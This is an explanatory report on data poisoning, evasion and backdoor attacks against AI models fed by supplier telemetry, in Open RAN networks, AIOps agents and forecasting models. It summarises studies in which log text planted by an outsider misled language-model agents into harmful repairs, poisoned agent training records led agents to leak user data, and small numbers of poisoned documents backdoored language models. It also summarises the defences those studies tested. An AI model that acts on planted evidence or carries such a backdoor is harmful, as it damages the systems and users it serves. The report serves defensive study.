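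In that study, controllers built from a well-planned experiment with 100 samples withstood poisoning better than those from one with 1,000. The extra samples may have given the attacker more values to adjust, even though more data usually makes a model more reliable. The result comes from a single simulated apartment and may not hold elsewhere.

False fault predictions can also activate protective systems unnecessarily. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), which describes a contest to find hidden triggers in forecasting models, warns that such predictions could repeatedly send a spacecraft into its protective "safe mode". A port or power station would have a similar problem if false predictions kept shutting it down.

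Engineers also make the attack harder, because they normally try out a new controller under supervision and can return to the old one. In the reactor and suspension studies, the falsification ends before the new controller starts, so accurate readings would show the plant swinging out of control almost immediately. A rival could hide this by continuing to falsify the readings, but Shinohara and colleagues leave that combination of poisoning the design and deceiving the staff for future work. Safety devices with their own sensors would still respond, unless the rival supplied those too. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting every reading that a strict safety limit depends on.

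If a supplier's technicians install and adjust the controller, adjusting it badly is simpler than poisoning its data. Poisoning would make sense mainly if the operator designs its own controller and relies on the supplier only for readings.

An operator is least likely to notice a corrupted controller that still works but performs worse. In the suspension study, the mildest falsifications left the system stable and the anomaly score unchanged. A disturbance halved in about 9 time steps with the clean controller, but took about 69 at a growth factor of 0.990. This slowdown would trigger no alarm or shutdown, and an engineer who noticed it would probably look for a worn part.

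## Can falsified measurements mislead the models that run phone networks and computer systems?

False measurements can mislead the models that tune phone networks and the language models that look after computer systems. In most experiments, though, researchers altered the data that a trained model received. There is much less evidence that false measurements can poison a model during training, and researchers have rarely considered an attacker who built the equipment.

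### Who writes a base station's reports

A traditional base station comes from a single vendor, which also designs the connections between its parts, so an operator cannot easily add another company's equipment. Open RAN lets an operator combine parts from several vendors. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) traces the design to 2018, when AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to promote open specifications. Open RAN appeals to operators who don't want to depend on one supplier, a concern familiar from the disputes over Huawei's equipment.

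The applications that run on an Open RAN controller and adjust the network may come from yet another company. One moves phones between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve. Another divides radio capacity among users, and a third saves energy by switching off cells that few people are using.

The applications rely on performance reports, which list figures such as each phone's connection speed, the delay and the amount of radio capacity in use. The company that made the units that calculate these figures therefore produces some of the data that the controller's models learn from, even if other companies supplied the controller and the models.

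*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an application that assigns a phone one more block of radio capacity for each fixed amount by which its reported speed falls below its target. Suppose that amount is 2 megabits per second and the target is 20. If the phone's reported speed is 14, the application assigns it three more blocks. If the phone was really getting 20, it did not need them, and other phones in a busy cell may go short.

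### False reports to a working controller

KPI stands for key performance indicator, the industry's name for the figures in these reports. Alimohammadi and colleagues used a commercial emulator to simulate 50 phones and three base stations for three hours, and recorded six indicators for each phone every second. For some phones, during randomly chosen periods, they replaced the true figures with random ones that were 20% to 50% higher on average and varied more. They assumed that an attacker could do this by interfering with the connection to the controller or by taking over a base-station unit, but a vendor that had built the unit would not have to take it over.

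The researchers judged how serious the consequences of the false figures would be for six uses of the controller, but they did not measure what its applications did with those figures.

| What the controller does | Likely result of false reports | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steers phones between cells | Phones move to the wrong cell and get a worse connection | High |
| Saves energy | Cells switch off while people are using them | High |
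| Shares out radio capacity | Services miss their quality targets | Moderate |
| Guarantees service to business customers | The operator breaks its contracts | Moderate |
| Aims antenna beams | Phones receive a weaker signal | Moderate |
| Tells apps such as virtual reality how good the connection is | Those apps adjust badly | Low |

These ratings apply to ordinary phone service. Alimohammadi and colleagues add that any of the six could be severe if a vital service depended on the connection.

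As a defence, the researchers trained a neural network to examine sequences of reports and label them as genuine or false before the applications used them. It caught between 62% and 99% of the false data, doing best on long sequences and large falsifications. The researchers expect small falsifications, which were the hardest to catch, to do less harm, but did not test this.

A vendor would probably be harder to catch than these results suggest. The network learned from labelled examples of the same kind of falsification it later had to find, but an operator would not know in advance what a vendor's false reports would look like. The three hours of data also left out the daily and weekly changes in traffic that a real detector would have to distinguish from an attack.

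Checking the reports took 40 to 50 milliseconds. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider this fast enough because the controller's decision cycles last between 10 milliseconds and a second. But the fastest applications, which must decide within 10 milliseconds, would have to act before the check finished.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested attacks on an application that recognises radio interference, using a small working 4G and 5G network, and on one that saves power, using an emulator. Their attacker could access the data inside the controller but knew nothing about the models in advance, and learned to imitate them by observing their decisions. The attacker then altered the data, which caused the applications to make wrong decisions and the network to perform worse. The attack worked about as well as earlier ones that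 required complete knowledge of the model, and two common defences did not stop it.

This attacker could be the maker of another application or an intruder who exploited the operator's mistakes, and did not control a base station. The Open RAN specifications require controllers to check an application's credentials when the operator installs it, but Gajjar and colleagues found that most controllers do not monitor what the application does afterwards. If the operator also lets the application change reports that it only needs to read, it could falsify data from any vendor's equipment. A base-station vendor can falsify only its own reports and would usually know less about the models that use them, so this attack's success is weak evidence of what a vendor could achieve.

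Both studies concern evasion, since neither changed the model, although Alimohammadi and colleagues call their attack "poisoning". *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists telemetry tampering as a form of "live data poisoning", even though it excludes attacks on training. A report of poisoned telemetry may therefore describe evasion.

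### Has anyone poisoned the training data?

Habler and colleagues described in 2022 how false live data could become training data. They examined the application that steers phones between cells, which uses a model to rate each phone's connection. They showed that someone could adjust a phone's signal so that the model rated an excellent connection as poor. This might flood the network with alerts and waste resources by moving phones that had no problem. But they tested only the rating model, on simulated data, because the software they used did not yet include other parts of the application, so no phone moved between cells.

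Their account of poisoning starts from the fact that operators retrain these models without checking the collected data for deliberate manipulation. Hijacked phones could send altered signals, which the model would rate wrongly. The network would store the signals with the wrong ratings, and the next version of the model would learn from both. The mistakes could eventually affect the phones of people uninvolved in the attack.

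Habler and colleagues did not run this attack, and it would work only if the model learned from its own earlier ratings. In their demonstration, the correct ratings came from thresholds that experts had set. If retraining used those thresholds, the altered signals would get the right label, and the new model would probably be harder to fool. Habler and colleagues also say that the kind of poisoning they have in mind requires full knowledge of the model and the ability to write to its training data, and according to their list of what each attacker can do, a phone provides neither.

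Suppliers have much more access on the same list. A company that provides the hardware on which the network's software runs could reach the training data and the model. For simplicity, the researchers assume that one company provides all of this hardware, which is the situation Open RAN is meant to avoid. They estimate that a developer of base-station software could reach only the raw data in three of the five ways of arranging the models that they consider. In the other two, part of the machine learning runs in the base station, so the developer could reach the model too. Habler and colleagues add that an intruder could use a supplier's products to reach the network without the supplier's knowledge.

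The clearest test of poisoned training in this field used photographs. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training data for an image classifier and tested a defence. They divided the training pictures into 15 groups, trained a separate model on each group and let the 15 models vote, so each poisoned picture could affect only one vote. Accuracy stayed at around 80% throughout. The attack caused fewer than 1% of the targeted pictures to be mislabelled when no more than 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% when 40% was poisoned.

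The researchers stopped at 40% because results get worse quickly as the poisoned share approaches half. If one vendor's base stations produced most of the records, false data could exceed that share and reach every group, so voting would offer little protection. Dividing the data more finely, into 500 groups, did not solve the problem, as accuracy fell to about 50% and training used over 200 watt-hours more energy. The experiment also provides little evidence of how a model of phone traffic would respond, because it used photographs rather than readings that follow one another in time.

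In their survey of Open RAN data, Mayhoub and colleagues mention two 2025 studies that are closer to the question. Luo-Chen and colleagues showed that poisoned data can affect both the accuracy of a model's predictions and the choice of which measurements and settings it uses. An engineer who relied on the poisoned data to redesign the model might therefore repeat the error. Lacava and colleagues studied backdoors in the controller's applications.

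The survey describes the risk at nearly every stage: phones, base-station units, the connections between them and the controller, the controller's applications and the stored training data. It also notes that no large public collection of Open RAN data exists, which probably explains why researchers have used emulators and photographs. Operators keep their measurements private for commercial and legal reasons. Until outside researchers can use them, it will be hard to tell how much a false report matters among the ordinary noise of a working network.

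An operator with several vendors can compare their reports, but a disagreement won't necessarily expose a false one. Mayhoub and colleagues note that vendors may define similar measurements differently and report them at different intervals. An operator might therefore get used to honest vendors disagreeing and dismiss a false report as another case of incompatible equipment.

### Planted evidence for language-model agents

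Some experimental phone networks also use language models. Mayhoub and colleagues describe agents that turn an operator's written instructions into network settings after reading performance reports, logs and past decisions. In tests of one such system, AgentRAN, the agents retrained an interference-prediction model without human help after network conditions changed. Automatic retraining removes a point at which an engineer might notice a problem with the data.

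Researchers have studied the effect of false telemetry on language models more closely in ordinary computer systems. AIOps (AI for IT operations) uses agents to read logs, performance figures and records of how requests moved through a system. The agents look for the cause of a fault, then suggest a repair or carry it out. Cisco is among the companies that have deployed such tools, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025).

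Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could mislead AI agents that manage computer systems. Their attacker had no account on the system, no knowledge of how it worked and no access beyond its public website. Websites commonly log what visitors send, especially when a request fails, so the attacker could put text into the log. The text gave a false explanation of a fault and recommended a harmful repair, such as returning to an older version of a program that had a known security flaw. The agents often accepted the text as evidence and recommended or carried out the repair.

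The researchers ran 180 trials on test versions of a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service, using two kinds of agent, two OpenAI models and three kinds of harmful repair. The attack succeeded in 90% of the trials on average. Agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. One agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in its explanation.

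More familiar attacks, in which the planted text orders the model to do something else, failed every time. In just over half of those tests, the agent recognised the text as malicious. The false diagnosis was more effective because it looked like part of the agent's job. It also got past most of the programs designed to catch planted instructions. Koetzle and Pasquini report in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that it evaded two of them every time and a third program 85% of the time.

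The 90% figure may not apply to current agents. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o but in 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, and both models are now old. The figure also counts cases where the agent only recommended the repair, which a careful engineer might have rejected. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded and could have made errors, although the researchers found none in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

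### How filtering stopped it

Pasquini and colleagues also built a filter that removes outsiders' text before it reaches the agent. During setup, a program sends a harmless marker through the public parts of the system and then searches the logs for it. An outsider could write text anywhere the marker appears, so from then on the filter replaces the text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link several errors to one user. Staff can still read the original logs.

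When the researchers repeated the attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded, and the agents diagnosed ordinary faults almost as well as before. Koetzle and Pasquini give three reasons why the filter works for logs, although planted instructions remain an unsolved problem elsewhere. The operator can know in advance what kinds of entries a system writes, those entries follow regular patterns, and an agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words to diagnose a fault. An agent that summarises web pages could not discard other people's text in this way, because it has to summarise that text.

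The filter could still miss an entry point that the setup did not find, or a log entry with no regular pattern. In the three test systems, it covered every entry point and log entry.

These attacks deceived a model that had already been trained, so they were also evasion. They would become poisoning only if someone later trained a model on the logs or on the agents' mistaken diagnoses, as a company might if it used records of past incidents to improve its agents. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this.

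Some agents also keep a memory of earlier work, which makes the boundary less clear. One of the two agents in the study could consider past failures in later decisions. A false diagnosis stored in such a memory could mislead the agent again without any training, but the memory would be easier to repair than a poisoned model because the operator could delete the false entry.

### When the supplier writes the log

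The filter would do little against a hostile supplier. It removes text from outside and leaves everything the system itself wrote, so an error message from the supplier's own software would reach the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues say that the filter cannot stop an attacker who has compromised the supply chain. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the system before setup, because anyone who could do that would already control the application, as a supplier that wrote it would.

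Other work on agents and logs has a similar limit. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent for investigating intrusions into cloud services and argues that any log a language model reads should be treated as untrusted. It covers attackers who insert text into log entries that the cloud provider then records faithfully, but it excludes attacks through the provider's own supply chain. Operators who followed its advice would be suspicious of what visitors sent but might still accept whatever their supplier's software reported.

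The outsider's success suggests that a supplier could also mislead such an agent, since the supplier has more control over what the agent reads. Pasquini and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues, in which the attacker's position was closer to a supplier's. The attacker already had extensive access and could tamper with the data that automated defenders of computer networks relied on. Those defenders learned by trial and error and were not language models, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the agents that companies now use.

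A temperature sensor on a crane reports numbers, so a supplier can't use it to give an agent a persuasive but false explanation. The supplier would have to falsify the readings so that they pointed to the wrong fault, and nobody has tested how often that would mislead an agent. But a supplier also writes fault codes, error messages and maintenance instructions, which an agent may read when it looks for the cause of a problem. Someone who wanted an operator to install a flawed update might find it easier to recommend it in a manual than to falsify a sensor.

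*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends that agents treat tickets, written procedures and similar documents only as leads, and check them against independent evidence before proposing a change. This should work against an outsider who can write to only one log. Against a supplier, the operator also needs evidence from another source, such as readings from another company's instrument. If an agent checked a crane's error message against the temperature reported by the same crane, the two could agree and still be false, because the same company could have written both.

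## Could sensor data carry a hidden backdoor?

Most of the false measurements in phone networks and computer systems misled models that were already trained. A backdoor enters a model during training and has no effect until its trigger appears. Researchers have put backdoors into forecasting models by altering stored readings, and into image models using real objects as triggers. But no public experiment appears to have shown that an altered sensor can put a working backdoor into a model through ordinary data collection and training.

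### What a backdoor needs

An attacker has to supply the trigger twice, first in training examples that pair it with a wrong result and again once the model is in use. Gu and colleagues did this to an image classifier in 2017, in an attack they called BadNets. The attack could make a model misread a stop sign, and the backdoor survived when they adapted the model to a new task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes later research. In 2018, researchers added backdoors to finished models without the original training data, and others poisoned an image classifier without making any single training picture look suspicious. The research then spread to language models, where Hubinger and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive standard safety training.

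### What changes when the data are readings

To put a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker usually has to get wrong labels into the training set. Many models trained on telemetry need no labels, because they learn to predict the readings themselves. A forecasting model might take three hours of readings as input and learn to predict the next three. All six hours come from the same sensors, so a company that makes a sensor could supply both the trigger and the false readings the model learns to predict from it, without access to the operator's staff or software.

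Other differences make the attack harder. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the first backdoor tests on models that forecast many channels (streams of readings from individual sensors) at once. They point out that the attacker must choose each false reading before its moment arrives, whereas someone altering a picture has no such deadline. The false forecast that the attacker wants the model to learn must also appear as readings in the training data, so it has to look plausible too. Because channels depend on one another, the attacker also has to consider sensors it doesn't control.

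A rival may make only one sensor among hundreds, but in these tests the attacker altered 30% of the channels and tried to change the forecasts for only those channels. With this method, a company that made a single flow meter in a large plant could at best expect to influence the forecast for that meter. A company that supplied all of a port's cranes could alter far more channels.

A rival may not need a backdoor. If it can make a sensor produce a trigger, it can also make the sensor produce other false readings, and these might mislead a clean model. A backdoor is worth the extra effort only if the poisoned model responds to the trigger much more strongly or reliably than a clean one would.

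### Backdoors in forecasts

Lin and colleagues used five sets of recorded data, three from road traffic, one from a weather station and one from electricity transformers. Each model took the past 12 readings from every channel and predicted the next 12. They poisoned 3% of the time points in the training data. Each of these points marked a run of several false readings, so more than 3% of the readings in the affected channels were false.

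On one of the traffic datasets, a clean model's forecasts missed the true values by an average of 17.3. Without the trigger, the poisoned model missed by 18.2, or about 6% more. When the trigger appeared, its forecasts came within 17.5 of the false pattern the researchers had chosen, so it followed that pattern about as accurately as it normally predicted traffic.

Across the five datasets, poisoning brought the forecasts between 44% and 84% closer to the attacker's pattern. On the weather and transformer data, the poisoned models were more accurate than clean ones on ordinary readings, so a routine accuracy check would have favoured them. The backdoor still worked when the share of poisoned points was halved to 1.5%. Altering more channels strengthened the attack at first and then weakened it, possibly because the relations among many altered channels were harder for the model to learn.

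Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned training data. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, even though they had been trained on clean data.

These backdoors affected forecasts of only the next 12 readings. *BadTime* (2025) extended the range to 720. For a sensor that reports every 15 minutes, that is an increase from three hours to seven and a half days. A utility that plans fuel purchases or repairs a week ahead would care much more about the longer forecast.

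Lin and colleagues edited a finished file in their tests, so they could look through the whole record before deciding which moments to alter. A sensor cannot do this while it is still producing the record. Unlike a working plant, road traffic and weather also don't react to a false reading.

### How many false examples it takes

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of false examples matters more. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger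 phrase with gibberish into the training data.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller, specialised dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

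Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data. Another possible reason comes from Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, who analysed a simplified forecasting model mathematically. The model predicts by averaging past examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the present one. Suppose it has 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. For the poisoned examples to make up 90% of the forecast, each must count 900 times as much as a clean one:

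(100 × 900) / (100 × 900 + 10,000 × 1) = 0.9

Sensor data can carry a hidden backdoor if the trigger is unlike anything in the clean data. Extra clean examples would then get almost no weight, so adding them would hardly weaken the backdoor.

The figure of 250 should not be applied to sensors. In text, an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would write by accident, but a motor's readings vary continuously and contain noise. A signal distinctive enough for a model to learn from a few examples may also be noticeable to an engineer, and one that resembles normal running would probably take more examples to learn. A manufacturer whose sensor writes every reading is not limited mainly by how many false examples it can supply, so needing only a few would help it mostly by leaving less for the operator to find.

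Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In the German test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Regular retraining might do the same to an industrial model if the sensor stopped supplying the trigger.

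### Corrupting the source instead of the dataset

Developers often train an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with websites or software tools, on records of a stronger agent's work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such records without editing them directly. They planted instructions to send users' private information to an outside server in the websites and tools that the stronger agent used. When the stronger agent obeyed, its action went into the records, and a smaller agent learned from them. A rival's sensor could poison training data in a similar way, because the operator would faithfully record whatever the sensor reported.

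In a simulated customer-service job at a shop, 200 of 4,000 training records contained the harmful action, and the smaller agent then leaked data in every test. On a set of test websites, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time with 1,242 poisoned records out of about 54,000 (2.3%). The training also made the agents better at their real work. In the shop, the share of tasks completed rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer who checked only performance would have seen only an improvement.

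Boisvert and colleagues also found that, before this training, the smaller agents obeyed the planted text 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the websites. The poisoned training made the attack about six times as successful in the shop and twice as successful on the websites, which is some evidence that a backdoor can be worth planting even for someone who controls what the model sees later. The comparison with sensor data is imperfect because the trigger was the planted instruction itself, and a temperature reading can't contain an instruction.

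The team ran four screening programs over the poisoned records. On the website records, the best one detected 69% without flagging any clean records, while the other three detected less than 7%. On the shop records, the best detected 21% but also flagged half of the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poisoned records would have gone undetected to create a backdoor, but they did not test this by training a model on the filtered data.

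Their argument is convincing for the shop, where 158 poisoned records would have remained. When the researchers put poisoned records directly into that dataset, 100 produced a 97% success rate, while 80 produced only 1% and 40 had no effect. The argument is weaker for the websites, where the best screening program would have left 372. In the direct test there, 225 records was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 produced a 99% success rate, so 372 might have produced anything from a weak backdoor to a reliable one.

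In another test, Boisvert and colleagues trained poisoned agents further on thousands of clean records. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in a simulated airline customer-service job and every time on the websites. Souly and colleagues saw a gradual weakening instead, but Boisvert's agents had started with much more poison, in a quarter to a half of their original training records.

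*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) summarises a 2020 study by Nguyen, Rieger, Miettinen and Sadeghi of a model that detects intrusions on internet-connected devices. The attackers gradually created a backdoor by adding small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the shapes a simulator uses to calculate how objects touch. A robot that practises in the simulator then learns false physics, even though nobody has edited the training records or the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) lists tampering during data collection as one way to plant a backdoor.

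### Finding a backdoor

An operator can look for a backdoor in the training data, the trained model or the live readings. Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences to forecasting. Most had been designed for classifiers, and few worked well. Several check a whole block of readings at once, so the clean channels in a block can mask the false ones. Others flag examples that a model learns unusually quickly, a common sign of poisoning in classifiers, but the forecasting model soon fitted poisoned and clean examples about equally well.

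The best program for checking live readings scored 0.55 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, and programs of this kind took 4 to 100 times as long as the forecast alone. The earlier defences that helped most retrained the model on data the operator had already verified as clean. An operator whose sensors have always come from a rival may have no such data.

Nguyen and colleagues' defence, also called TimeGuard, does not need verified data and checks each channel separately. A model learns a backdoor most easily from examples that closely resemble one another, so poisoned stretches of a record tend to look unusually alike. TimeGuard therefore begins training on the stretches that look most varied and then cautiously adds others.

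The table gives results against Lin and colleagues' attack. The main figures measure how far the forecast is from the attacker's pattern when the trigger appears, so higher is better for the operator. The figures in brackets are forecasting errors without the trigger, so lower is better.

| Recorded data | No defence | Best earlier defence, with verified clean data | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
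| Road traffic | 14.2 (17.6) | 22.4 (19.0) | 39.3 (18.0) |
| Weather | 15.9 (10.8) | 56.4 (11.7) | 66.5 (10.7) |
| Electricity transformers | 0.81 (1.11) | 1.42 (1.27) | 1.44 (1.27) |

TimeGuard did very well on road traffic data, and still worked there when the attacker altered every channel. On the transformer data, which are the most like industrial telemetry, it was barely better than the earlier defence and made ordinary forecasts 14% less accurate. The standard test also poisoned only 3% of the points in time, and a manufacturer could put its pattern into much more of the record.

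In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began TrojAI, a programme that focused on detecting backdoors in finished models. IARPA ran it because many organisations get models from others and never see the training data. The programme used "Trojan" to mean a backdoor in a model, not a hidden circuit. NIST built collections of clean and poisoned models, and teams submitted programs to tell them apart. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report, which IARPA dated 23 January 2026.

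The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models. It usually needs a reference set of similar models, which a phone company might have but a port with only one model for predicting crane failures would not. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method, particularly on larger models. In Nguyen and colleagues' forecasting tests, however, the defence that used trigger inversion gave almost no protection, because its search spread across all the channels when only some were poisoned.

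In a 2024 TrojAI contest round on language models, detectors from four teams separated the clean and poisoned models without a mistake. The evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues point out that an unreliable backdoor may still suit an attacker who can try the trigger many times. A sensor that reports every minute would give an attacker many chances to do so.

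A detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, and many were sensitive to details such as how fast the model had learned during training. The contests covered images, text, reinforcement learning and computer security, including models that identify malicious network traffic, but not models that forecast industrial readings. The programme also did little work on finding poisoned training data. An operator that trains its own model has an advantage over the organisations TrojAI set out to help, because it can inspect the historian as well as the model.

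Finding a suspicious pattern in a model would not show whether someone had planted it. TrojAI teams found that clean models can develop "natural Trojans" by learning accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass because the two appeared together in training pictures. A maintenance model might similarly learn to predict a failure whenever a technician disconnects a sensor, if the two often happened on the same day. Someone could exploit such a shortcut without having created it.

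Reese and colleagues also concluded that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone, though several techniques reduced the danger while preserving most of a model's accuracy.

### From a real sensor to a trained model

Research on images has come closest to showing that a trigger can pass through a working sensor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, most of which showed an everyday object that served as a trigger for a face-recognition model. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reviews similar work, including a test on a system that finds road lanes for self-driving cars. Researchers altered that system's training images on a computer, and a real object later set off the backdoor. The cameras in these studies worked properly, and the trigger was an object in front of them.

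The attacker runs the risk that ordinary sensor readings will set off the backdoor by accident. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) used about 21,000 photographs taken over two months, of which more than 8,000 showed objects other than the trigger, to test whether these activated the backdoor by mistake. A similar test for a pump or crane would need months of normal running, including starts, stops, faults and repairs. Without it, the attacker would have little idea how often the model would misbehave without the trigger.

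Altered hardware can also give a model a backdoor without affecting its training data. In *Evil from Within* (2023), researchers put a hardware Trojan into a commercial chip design that runs machine-learning models. The chip changed 30 parameters (0.069%) of a traffic-sign recognition model. The model and its software stayed intact outside the chip, so inspecting them would not have revealed the backdoor. This matters for equipment that comes with a built-in model, but the altered part was the processor, not a sensor.

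The closest existing experiment to a direct test used a cooling fan. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, attached a vibration sensor to the fan and trained a small device on its normal vibration. While the fan ran normally, they used sound to make the sensor report vibrations like those of a faulty fan. The device was designed for machines with several normal operating modes, so when it detected the new pattern, it trained an extra model on it. When the fan later vibrated abnormally, the vibration matched the extra model and the device classified it as normal.

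Here a physical attack on a real sensor did change what a model learned. Unlike a manufacturer's backdoor, the attack used an ordinary sensor that the researchers deceived from outside, and it had no separate trigger because they had taught the device to accept the same fault they wanted to hide. They also assumed that nobody looked at the sensor's data or checked the training. An engineer who knew that the fan had only one normal speed might have noticed that the device had learned two.

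*SenTrojan* provides the altered sensors that Ino and colleagues lacked, but its researchers did not train a model on the readings. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trigger from such a sensor would survive the processing that plant data ordinarily goes through before it reaches a training set. Controllers smooth readings, data historians may store averages instead of every value, and engineers discard records that look faulty. Any of these steps could accidentally remove a brief signal.

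## Has it happened, and why would a rival choose it?

The primer by Hershkovitz presents four cases as real-world data poisoning. Two were experiments, and none involves a supplier's equipment. If a supplier had been caught poisoning an operator's model through its own equipment, the case would belong in the primer.

In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed that someone could time Wikipedia edits to appear in the periodic copies that AI developers download. They estimated that at least 6.5% of English-language articles could be poisoned this way. They also showed that about $60 could buy enough expired web domains to poison 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION. In the drug-dose study, from 2018, false training records changed a model's recommended dose for three-quarters of patients, by an average of 93%. The researchers built that model for the study, and no clinic used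 it.

The other two cases happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations. Twitter users sent it abuse, and within 16 hours it was denying the Holocaust, so Microsoft shut it down. Of the four cases, Tay is the most like an industrial model that keeps retraining, because other people controlled what it learned from, but the damage was obvious within a day.

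The Pravda network planted more than 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that the network "successfully poisons" AI training data, citing the fact that chatbots such as ChatGPT gave no warning when people asked about its content. Missing warnings don't show that the network's pages changed any model during training, because a chatbot that looks up web pages while it answers could repeat the network's claims without having learned them.

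Hershkovitz's chapter on critical infrastructure describes what poisoning could do but reports no incident. For example, poisoned demand forecasts could leave a grid short of power in a heatwave, and a small group of compromised vehicles could upload false telemetry that biases a shared navigation model. Elsewhere, the primer mentions several recent poisoning incidents that investigators traced to private firms working with states. Those incidents targeted public collections of models rather than equipment, and the primer cites mostly research papers and surveys for them.

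How much the lack of a confirmed case should count depends on how likely investigators were to expose one. If someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some supplier has poisoned a customer's model, and investigators would have exposed such a case nine times in ten, hearing of none should cut the estimate to about 2%. If they would have exposed it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

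The chance of exposure is probably low, because a poisoned model is hard to tell from one that performs badly for other reasons. An operator that did find something might stay quiet to protect its reputation, and a government might classify the finding. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that suppliers have behaved honestly, but it is not evidence that they have cheated and hidden it well.

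### A cipher company that belonged to spies

There is much better evidence that states will rig equipment before they sell it. The Swiss company Crypto AG made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. According to Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South*, its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker ones to other customers. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines.

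The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes because the keys were shorter. Contrary to some early accounts, they had no back door and did not give away their keys. The agencies still had to intercept the messages and break them, but they knew exactly how the machines worked and had the computers to do it. Someone who opened a machine to look for an undocumented radio, as inspectors later did with solar inverters, would have found nothing suspicious.

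The operation produced useful intelligence for decades. By the early 1980s, Crypto AG machines supplied more than half of the intelligence gathered by the US National Security Agency (NSA) group that covered almost everywhere outside the Soviet Union and Asia. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, recalled that the agency could answer President Carter's questions about what Iran's leaders were thinking about 85% of the time.

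When some customers became suspicious, the company's service visits helped protect the secret. Argentina feared that its ciphers were weak and repeatedly called in Crypto AG engineers, who applied fixes that the NSA and the BND had approved. In 1977 an engineer who did not know the secret went to Damascus and actually repaired Syria's machines. American and German codebreakers could no longer read Syrian messages, and the company dismissed him. A port that doubted its crane's temperature readings would probably also begin by calling the maker's technicians.

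*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information about who owned Crypto AG from autumn 1993. The service withheld this from the defence minister, even while the federal police were investigating the company in 1994 and 1995. The police gave up without establishing who owned it. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and summarises the committee's findings, only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew.

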